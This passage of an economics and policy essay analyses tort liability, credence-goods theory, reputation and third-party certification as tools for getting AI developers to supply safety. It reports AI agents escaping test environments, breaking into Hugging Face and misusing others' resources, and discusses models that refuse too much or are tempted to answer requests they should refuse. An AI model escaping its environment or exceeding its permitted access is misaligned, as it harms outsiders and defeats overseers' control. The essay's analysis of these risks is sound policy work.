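Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. The duty doesn't come from a contract, so a developer owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Outsiders who never accepted the developer's terms have an advantage over customers, because they aren't bound by its disclaimers or its cap on damages.

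| Route | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this foreseeably caused injury or property damage | The victim has to trace the harm to the developer and to a lack of care |
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Courts seldom add new activities to the list |
| Public enforcement | The developer broke a law, such as one against deception or public nuisance | Officials choose whom to sue, and victims may get nothing |

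Foreseeability may be the easiest part to prove in a negligence case over an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Two years before that attack, van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated negligence with almost the same situation, in which researchers ask a model to create a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards.

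Causation is harder to prove when the attacker is unknown. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if someone uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Hugging Face had the skill to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI eventually admitted responsibility. A small business that found a strange charge on its account would probably have neither advantage.

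A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing in negligence, even if its tests still harm people. Suppose an experiment is worth 3 to a developer but causes an expected harm of 5 to outsiders even after every reasonable precaution, so it should not be run. Under negligence, the developer expects to pay nothing and goes ahead, while under strict liability it expects to pay 5 and cancels the experiment. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

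Strict liability already applies to a few activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though courts are reluctant to extend the category. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that courts usually don't apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. A break-in by a model that the developer is still running in tests should therefore make a better case for strict liability than one by a model already in a customer's hands.

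### Why lost income often doesn't count

Courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income in negligence because the loss was purely financial.

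The usual reason for this rule is that financial losses spread without a natural limit. If an AI agent disabled a platform like Hugging Face for a week, companies that rely on it might miss deadlines, their customers might lose sales, and those customers' suppliers might lose orders. A court that allowed the first claim would struggle to explain why it rejected the last. But excluding these losses weakens the incentive to prevent them. In the example, if only 2 of the outsiders' 10 in losses were property damage, a seller who paid every valid claim would owe 2, which is too little to make the extra safety worthwhile.

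The rule matters especially for AI agents because they can damage many things that are not physical. Courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The federal law against hacking lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in, but generally only from someone who gained access intentionally. A developer would argue that it never intended its agents to leave the test. The law also bars suits over the negligent design of software.

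Van der Merwe and colleagues add that tort law deals poorly with harms spread thinly over many people, and with harms such as election interference that are neither injury nor property damage. A developer's limited wealth, discussed earlier, also limits what tort law can do. They conclude that tort law is a useful supplement to regulation but can't replace it.

### California's case against OpenAI

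A government can sue without showing a loss of its own. State attorneys general began pressing OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent the company a letter on August 4 on behalf of several states, and the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

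California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models in secure and closely monitored environments. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river.

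In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments, knew that its testing environment was flawed, and in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California makes this section's economic argument in legal terms, that people who use computers shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

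OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair complaint about competition, since an order that binds only OpenAI could help rivals whose tests are no safer. It is a weaker defence in court, because it is harder for any developer to call an escape unforeseeable when more of them have seen their agents escape. OpenAI also points to its published reports, but the California Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

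The nuisance claim is uncertain because courts disagree on how far such claims reach. A California appeals court upheld one in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, declining to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's tests are closer to traditional nuisance cases than either of these, because the alleged danger comes from what the company does on its own computers rather than from how customers use something it sold. But a nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and the best-documented attack hit one company. California will have to persuade the court that the risk to everyone else is enough.

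Even if California won, OpenAI might not have to pay for the harm. The state's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, but an experimental model that nobody has bought has earned little or nothing directly. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more, because it wouldn't depend on measuring either harm or profit.

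### Proposals in Congress

Senators proposed new duties for developers twice in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care could spare people outside the contract from having to argue that the developer owed them anything. But overriding state laws could remove stronger protection. California's suit might survive because it relies on general laws that aren't specific to AI, though OpenAI would probably argue otherwise.

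In the other proposal, described in Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators of both parties call for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, to give them more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Making users liable would give them a reason to pay for safety that protects strangers. In the example, a buyer who expected to pay the outsiders' losses of 10 would spend 4 to avoid them. But that works only if the buyer can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which customers of AI developers currently can't do. User liability also doesn't address tests that involve no user. Criminal liability may also make employees slower to report an escape, for fear of prosecution.

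In October, House Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A rule like this is close to what the example requires, particularly if it covers financial loss and doesn't require proof of carelessness. It would fit the 2026 break-ins well, since no developer intended them.

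The word "unintended" could also limit the rule. When a criminal tells a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the model does what its user intended, so the hospital might have to rely on ordinary negligence. A developer might also argue that a customer's careless instructions caused an agent's behaviour. Opponents can object that the rule would make developers liable for harms that even great care couldn't prevent, and might discourage useful work such as testing whether models can find security flaws. This objection has some merit, because developers aren't paid for the benefits that such research brings to outsiders. But it is weaker when the victims are outsiders than when they are customers, because customers can choose a different supplier.

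Hashim and colleagues mainly object that the bill would act too slowly. The government would get emergency powers to stop dangerous models almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months. Congress would also have to pass it, and only one of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican.

The bill's other provisions could make its liability rule more effective. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among them, and states could still adopt stronger laws. Outsiders can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, and the Australian government took about three months to learn of the one at Medicare. If victims in the example could prove and collect for only a quarter of their losses of 10, effective liability would be 2.5, and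 sellers would still leave out the extra safety. If prompt reports raised that share to half, effective liability would be 5, and sellers would include the extra safety whether or not their customers could verify it.

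## What the market settles into when neither condition holds

Buyers of AI services can seldom prove how much work went into an answer, and developers seldom pay when the answer does harm. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that when both protections are missing completely, every seller gives every buyer the cheap treatment (Proposition 4). Buyers expect this, so trade either continues at a low price or stops.

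### Why the cheap treatment takes over

The garage decides last, so the derivation starts with its decision. The owner can't tell which repair the garage did, so the garage always bills the higher of its two prices. The cheap repair costs it 2 instead of 6, and it pays nothing if the car still doesn't run, so it does the cheap repair on every car.

Owners foresee this, so in the baseline example they expect a repair that works half the time, which is worth 5 on average. Competition pushes the price down to 2, the cost of the cheap repair, so owners gain 3, compared with 6 if sellers were honest. A monopolist would make the same repairs but charge 5 and keep the gain of 3.

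A well-meaning garage can't attract customers by charging more and promising better work. If it charged 4, the average cost of honest repairs, owners would still expect the cheap repair and go to a rival that charges 2.

When diagnosis is free, trade continues only if (1 − *h*)*v* is at least *c*, where *h* is the chance of a major problem, *v* the value of a solution and *c* the cost of the cheap treatment. Suppose 80% of car owners need the expensive repair and a working car is worth 9. The cheap repair works one time in five, so it is worth 1.8 on average, which is less than it costs. The market closes, even though giving each car the repair it needs would cost 5.2 on average and leave a gain of 3.8.

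A market can also stay open after losing most of its value. If a working car is worth 10 and three-quarters of owners need the expensive repair, honest garages would create a gain of 5 per car. Without either protection, owners pay 2 for a repair worth 2.5, and the gain is 0.5. Continued trade is therefore poor evidence that buyers are getting what they need. (In the laboratory, 45% of buyers traded even where the theory predicted no trade.)

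Dulleck and Kerschbamer add in a footnote that buyers must at least be able to tell whether the seller did anything. If they can't, the garage charges for repairs without doing any work. Owners expect this, so they don't buy repairs, and the market shuts down however much a working car is worth to them.

### Visible tasks and hidden safety work

An AI service combines qualities that users can see with others that they can't, and the theory makes a different prediction for each. Suppose a developer spends 2 on a task worth 10 to a user, who can see that it gets done. Hidden safety work would spare the user an expected loss of 3, but it would cost another 1, which the developer saves by skipping it. A user who expects this values the service at 7, buys it for 2 and gains 5. If the developer did the safety work and charged 3, the user would gain 7. Users who expect the work to be skipped would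 stop buying only if the expected loss rose above 8, and those who wrongly trusted the developer would keep buying even then.

Taken strictly, the footnote implies that developers do no safety work that buyers can't detect. Work such as training a model to follow instructions is an exception, because it also improves something buyers can see.

The timing of costs also matters, because sellers have no reason to cheat if both treatments cost them the same at the time of sale. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use this to explain a 2001 result by Winand Emons, in which a monopolist must install capacity before it can treat anyone. If buyers can see that it has enough capacity, they trust it, because using that capacity properly costs nothing extra. If they can see neither the capacity nor the treatment, the monopolist installs none and nobody trades. Safety training resembles capacity, since a developer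 pays for most of it before launch. A developer that could prove it had done the training would have little reason to undo it afterwards, so customers may need proof of what happened before launch more than proof about each answer.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare their closed market to George Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars. Suppose half of all used cars are good, worth 8 to their owners and 10 to buyers, and the rest are "lemons", worth 2 to their owners and 4 to buyers. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7, so the owners of good cars keep them and only lemons sell. In Proposition 4, by contrast, every garage could do the expensive repair, but none does. Keeping out the owners of lemons would fix Akerlof's market, but excluding some garages would achieve little if the others had the same reason to undertreat.

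### Two developers and a better model that neither builds

Some AI buyers can recognise quality, so the real market lies between honest trade and the outcome in Proposition 4. In a March 2026 preprint, Zhang, Li and Bao model such a market with two developers, who each choose a low-quality or a high-quality AI model. The better model makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment. Its developer can buy truthful certification, such as an outside audit, but only some users understand it. The others judge by price and speed. Users also find one developer's product more convenient than the other's, so a slightly cheaper rival doesn't take every customer.

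The preprint gives only formulas, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the better model saves each user 10 in errors, its slowness costs the user 1, and it costs 2 more to run. The net gain is then 7 for each user who gets it. If a fifth of users understand the evidence for its quality, the average perceived advantage is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 per user.

Suppose also that two developers with equally good models would each charge 3 above their running costs. They split the market, so each earns 1.5 per user in the whole market. If one of them upgrades, its profit before the fixed investment is

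(3*t* + *A* − *k*)² / 18*t*

where *t* is that markup of 3, *A* is the perceived advantage and *k* is the extra running cost. This comes to 64/54, or about 1.19. Upgrading has lowered the developer's profit before it has paid anything for development.

If one developer built the better model, that model would attract 44% of users, and the total gain would be about 3.1 per user in the market. It is therefore worth building at any fixed cost below 3.1, but neither developer builds it. If both had better models, either could raise its profit by going back to the worse one. Zhang and colleagues call this situation a quality trap.

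Leaving aside the fixed cost, upgrading raises profit only if the perceived advantage exceeds the extra running cost. Here the advantage is 1 and the extra running cost is 2. Stronger competition barely matters while the cost is larger than the advantage. For example, if users cared half as much about convenience, *t* would fall to 1.5, and upgrading would still lower profit by about 0.3.

The preprint considers three policies. The table applies them to the example with a fixed cost of 1 per user in the market.

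| Policy | What it changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | More users recognise the better model | If 60% understand the evidence, one developer upgrades and wins two-thirds of the market |
| Minimum standard | The law bans the low-quality model | Both upgrade and the total gain is 5, but each developer's profit falls from 1.5 to 0.5 |
| Liability | The low-quality model becomes more expensive to sell | One developer upgrades if liability adds 4 per user to the cost of the worse model, and both do if it adds 5 |

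The certification result assumes that somebody else pays for the evidence. It also requires a much larger share of informed users than the fifth in the example, since the first developer upgrades only when about 56% of users understand the evidence.

Competition can also cause the trap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to users' limited understanding. It forces the better developer to leave part of the benefit with its users, so the developer may not collect enough to cover its investment. In this example, even if every user understood the evidence, no developer would upgrade at a fixed cost between about 3.2 and 5.8, although society would gain.

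A minimum standard avoids the problem of understanding but treats every use alike. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for work such as medicine, where errors are costly and hard to spot. With these costs, a standard does more harm than good if avoiding errors is worth less than 5 to the average user, as it may be for casual drafting. It can also drive developers out of the market. If the fixed cost is above 1.5, both developers would lose money and have no reason to stay, but the calculated benefit assumes that they do.

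Liability works even when no user understands the evidence. One developer upgrades when its effective liability is 4 per user, less than half of the 10 in errors that the better model prevents. Because the 4 is effective liability, the damages for a proven failure would have to be higher. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much liability could keep useful services off the market or make models refuse too many requests.

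### What customers reward

More than a billion people use AI, and spending on it is high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. These sales are as consistent with an honest market as they are with Proposition 4 in a market where the task is visible and worth doing.

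We can learn more about what customers can judge from their complaints. Mowshowitz considers that quarter's growth slow for Anthropic, and partly blames the quality of OpenAI's Astra, the data-retention rules for Anthropic's Fable model, and users' dislike of three of its Opus models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September in response to criticism about cost, data sharing and a readiness to refuse requests. Customers could notice all of these things themselves, which fits the prediction that developers compete over visible qualities. The complaint about refusals suggests a worse problem for safety, because a refusal is often the only part of a safety system that customers see, and they may see it as a fault.

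### What developers spend on safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate is evidence against the strictest version of the theory, which predicts no undetectable safety work. It doesn't show whether Anthropic spends enough, since nobody knows the right share. It also leaves out salaries and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

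Staffing estimates have the same weakness. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a small group for such a large industry, but the comparison doesn't show how many people the work requires.

The largest published commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, which has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. It planned to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, including support for independent testing and safety research. This spending is little evidence of what goes into a model, because a foundation can fund such work generously while the company undersupplies safety in its own products.

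In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3.

| | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The leading companies did best on what outsiders can read and worst on preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe. Proposition 4 predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that publishing a document is easier than solving an open research problem. The differences between companies fit Proposition 4 badly, because sellers who care only about profit should all choose the cheap treatment. Zhang and colleagues' model does allow one developer to offer a better product when enough customers recognise it.

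Companies may also have aims other than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally appoint most of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but also thinks Anthropic is more willing to pay for safety than the filing suggests. Anthropic's mission could explain why it scores higher than its rivals, but so could a strategy of selling to cautious companies.

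### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On September 1, it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A profit-seeking seller with no liability wouldn't have held back a product that customers wanted. The precautions mainly protected potential victims of hackers. Selfish customers wouldn't pay for that protection even if they could verify it, so demand doesn't easily explain the delay.

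Several other pressures could explain the Astra delay. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the attack on Hugging Face had set off a wider change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely. If so, OpenAI was reacting to a failure that everybody could see. The US government had also shown that it could stop a release when the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, within days of its launch. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they had to reassure investors and governments as well as customers. The timing fits all of these explanations, and OpenAI's managers may also just have been worried about the model.

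Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is weaker evidence of restraint. The company had no plans to sell it, but told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it never intends to release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Anthropic was also using Model 2 heavily for its own work, which exposes outsiders to some of the same risks as selling it would.

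### What employees fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who in November described the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. These accounts support the theory's assumption that sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. They are not evidence of undertreatment, because no customer has received those models. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

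The employees also disagree about whether anyone can make such models safe, and some want training to stop. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the expensive treatment always works. If no reliable treatment exists, a developer can spend heavily and still have an unsafe model, and customers who could verify its spending still wouldn't know whether the model was safe. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

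### Hidden quality or fear of rivals

Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to keep building. This explanation is easy to confuse with Proposition 4, since both predict too little safety. They differ on what would happen if the market changed:

| Why developers might supply too little safety | If a developer had no rivals | If customers could verify safety |
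|---|---|---|
| Customers can't see it | It would still skimp | It could charge for safety and would have more reason to supply it |
| Rivals would overtake a careful developer | It could afford to take longer | Safety would improve only if customers preferred it to a faster or more capable model |
| Most of the harm falls on outsiders | It would still skimp | Little would change |
| Nobody knows how to make the model safe | It could wait for better methods | Customers would learn that the model was unsafe |

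The companies' own promises fit fear of rivals better than they fit Proposition 4. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of them made pausing depend on what competitors do. A garage in Proposition 4 undertreats its customers whatever other garages do, so it would have no reason to add such a condition. But a company that wanted to save money could also cite its rivals as an excuse.

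Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted use of its models over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts that the department cut its use of Claude, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Better proof of what Claude would refuse to do wouldn't have kept Anthropic the contract, because the department objected to the refusals themselves.

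## Reputation, certification and licensing as substitutes

If customers can't prove what they bought and developers seldom pay for bad results, something else has to make undertreatment unprofitable. A developer may worry about its reputation, an outside body may certify its work, or a government may decide what it can sell.

| Substitute | What it replaces | Information it needs | How it fails |
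|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Liability, because the seller loses future trade instead of paying damages | News of past failures | Failures are rare, come late or stay hidden |
| Certification | Verifiability, because an expert inspects the work for the buyer | Access to the developer's models and records, and a standard to judge them by | The auditor pleases whoever pays it |
| Certification with liability protection | Verifiability, in exchange for some liability | The same | A lenient certificate leaves victims with neither protection |
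| Approval before release | The buyer's judgment, and liability to outsiders | Tests that tell dangerous models from safe ones | The regulator blocks safe models or passes dangerous ones |

### How much future trade has to be at stake

Suppose a garage earns a margin of *m* on each visit by a regular customer and values a profit at the next visit at *δ* times the same profit today. If it stays honest, that customer's future visits are worth *δm* + *δ*²*m* + …, which adds up to *δm*/(1 − *δ*). If it cheats once, it gains *g*, but with probability *q* the customer finds out and never comes back. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

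*g* ≤ *q* × *δm*/(1 − *δ*)

In the baseline example, *g* is 4. If *δ* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9*qm*. If customers always notice undertreatment, a margin of 0.44 is enough to keep the garage honest. If they notice one time in ten, the margin has to be 4.44, which leaves them little of the surplus of 6. If they notice less than about 7% of the time, no margin they would accept is high enough. Reputation therefore works only when prices are above cost, and competition that drives margins to zero removes the garage's incentive to be honest.

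Delay weakens it too. If the customer finds out by the tenth visit instead of the next one, the future trade at stake falls from 9*m* to about 3.5*m*, and the garage can cheat again in the meantime. Iowa State University's *The economics of the automotive repair trade* describes garages that could make do with their existing staff when skilled mechanics are scarce, and warns that customers may take a long time to notice.

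Rare failures are the main difficulty for AI safety. In the earlier example, a check costs $1 a year per subscriber and removes a one-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 loss. If each subscriber's future business is worth $1,000 in profit, a developer that skips the check expects to lose 10 cents a year per subscriber from victims who leave. The check pays for itself only if each failure drives away at least ten customers, so the developer's incentive to run it depends more on publicity than on the victim's own reaction.

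Safety failures usually become public as sudden bad news. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains a 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which quality depends on past investment and customers learn about it only through breakdowns. Firms with a good reputation keep investing because they have a lot to lose, while firms with a poor one cut back. A firm that has had a breakdown never invests again. If AI developers behave like this, a scandal could make the developer involved less careful.

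A long good record can also make a firm careless. In a model by Mailath and Samuelson, even a careful firm sometimes has bad results, so customers of a firm with an excellent record blame a failure on bad luck. The firm can then stop taking care. It keeps an incentive to be careful only if customers think it may have changed, for example under new managers. Customers of AI developers have good reason to think so, because developers replace their models every few months.

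We can't infer from sales figures how strongly customers punish unsafe developers. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly during the summer of the break-ins, but it might have grown faster without them. It might also have grown more slowly without them, since the attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents and could have sent customers to Anthropic.

### When reputation makes an honest seller cheat

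*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that concern for reputation can destroy a market that would otherwise work. Each motorist in the model visits a mechanic once. The car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic knows which. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2. Most mechanics are honest and care about each customer's payoff as if it were their own, but 1% are dishonest and always replace the engine. A dishonest mechanic is right half the time, so hiring one is worth −0.5 on average. If honest mechanics make the right repair, motorists will hire a mechanic as long as the chance that the mechanic is dishonest is at most two-thirds.

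An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a dishonest one always does, so each new engine doubles the odds that a mechanic is dishonest. If his first eight jobs are all new engines, the chance reaches 72% and nobody hires him again. Suppose an honest mechanic has done seven engines and no tune-ups, and his eighth customer really needs an engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 and loses all future business. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves he is honest, and then gains 1 from every later customer. The tune-up is worth it if his discount factor, *δ*, is above 0.75.

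Motorists can foresee that after seven engine replacements, even an honest mechanic would give every car a tune-up. That is also worth −0.5 to them on average, so they stay away. A seventh replacement therefore drives customers away just as an eighth did, and a mechanic who has done six is also tempted to give every car a tune-up. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer, so nobody hires the mechanic, even though 99% of mechanics are honest.

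This complete collapse depends on the assumption that a mechanic who has proved his honesty always gets hired. Without it, some trade can survive, but according to Wolitzky, an honest mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) traces the result to two conditions: customers can stay away, and anything the seller does to attract them might look like the work of a bad seller. News about whether the repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless it is perfectly accurate. Sellers who are honest regardless of the effect on their reputation can solve it, but only if they are common enough compared with bad ones. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that when motorists see only a mechanic's recent jobs, the market still fails if their memory is long, and reputation becomes useless if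 it is short.

An AI model's refusals resemble the engine replacements in Ely and Välimäki's example of a car mechanic. A careful model refuses dangerous requests, an overcautious one also refuses harmless requests, and customers can't always tell from a refusal which kind they are using. A developer with a reputation for overcaution may therefore be tempted to let its model answer some requests it should refuse. The comparison isn't exact, because customers can test a model with requests they know to be harmless. Many customers also use the same model every day, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses caused by such reputational concerns are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives.

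### Private regulators licensed by the government

A certifier can verify what buyers can't, for example by inspecting a developer's safety tests. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments create a competitive market for this kind of oversight. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license and audit private regulators, and require companies to buy their services.

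Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't turn their goals into technical rules quickly enough, and that industry bodies that write such rules end up making value judgments that belong to elected governments. They propose that the government set the goals and competing private regulators choose the methods. A regulator of banks, for instance, could build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

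The proposal works best where the government can measure the outcome. For example, it can count fraudulent transactions and withdraw the licence of a private regulator whose banks have too many. For AI catastrophes, the government would have to judge the regulator by its methods, because it can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. The regulator's work would then be a credence good, with the government as the buyer.

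Voluntary certification also works only if someone wants the certificate. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Fortune (2026) reports his view that large companies may demand audits before they buy AI models, to make sure the models work as promised and don't pose hidden risks. Insurers and investors might also demand them. This could help with the qualities customers care about, but customers have less reason to demand audits of dangers to third parties.

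### Liability protection in exchange for a certificate

Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, proposes that government-licensed private bodies publish safety standards and audit participating developers about once a year. Joining would be voluntary, but to attract developers, the proposal would exempt certified developers from tort liability when their customers misused their models to harm others.

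Ball compares AI to the telephone system, whose owners aren't liable when a fraudster uses it. But the protection he proposes would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm caused by a model that escaped during a developer's own tests. If a private body proved negligent, the government could withdraw its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Ball also suggests that protection could weaken or end above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

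A developer will spend no more on this protection than it expects lawsuits to cost. In the earlier example, extra safety costs 4, is worth 1 to the buyer and prevents 10 in harm to outsiders. Suppose the harm comes from criminals who misuse the service, and victims can recover a quarter of it from the developer. A certificate that required the extra safety would save the developer 2.5 in damages and let it charge buyers 1 more. The total gain of 3.5 is less than the cost of 4, so the developer would turn the certificate down. It would accept one that required only a measure costing 1 and preventing almost no harm, and victims would then lose even the 2.5 they could have recovered.

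Developers would be more willing to accept a demanding standard if they faced stronger liability, so the proposal depends on the threat of the lawsuits it would replace. It may be most useful for protecting careful developers from courts that wrongly blame them.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a California bill that would have given AI developers protection from tort liability in exchange for certification failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a weaker version, a pilot that lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations. Their certificates help a company in court but do not fully shield it.

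### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

AI Frontiers objects that developers in these schemes would typically choose and pay their certifiers. A strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. AI Frontiers proposes requiring insurance instead.

The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasises the separation of roles, in which one organisation would build the AI system, another would test it, and the government would set the safety standard. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer compares verification to a crash test of the product, not an audit of whether a developer kept its word. This separation answers the worry that developers would write their own tests, but not the objection about testers' income, because a crash-test laboratory can also depend on the carmaker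 for its income.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had already separated these roles, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The government set the pollution limits and certified the auditors, but industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in two regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one.

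| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

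Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The usual fee was too low to cover the cost of the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found an improvement when they compared each firm's work under the two systems. The better results therefore don't seem to come from more honest firms joining the new system. Licensing hadn't been enough to keep auditors honest under the old rules, even though audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false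 reports. Auditors also had a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency attracted more customers.

Since Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Independent payment might have achieved little without the repeat readings, because a plant could still have bribed its auditor.

Repeat checks would also be harder for AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same equipment, but two honest auditors of an AI model may try different scenarios and reach different results, which makes a lenient auditor harder to identify. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund should be easier, though, because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

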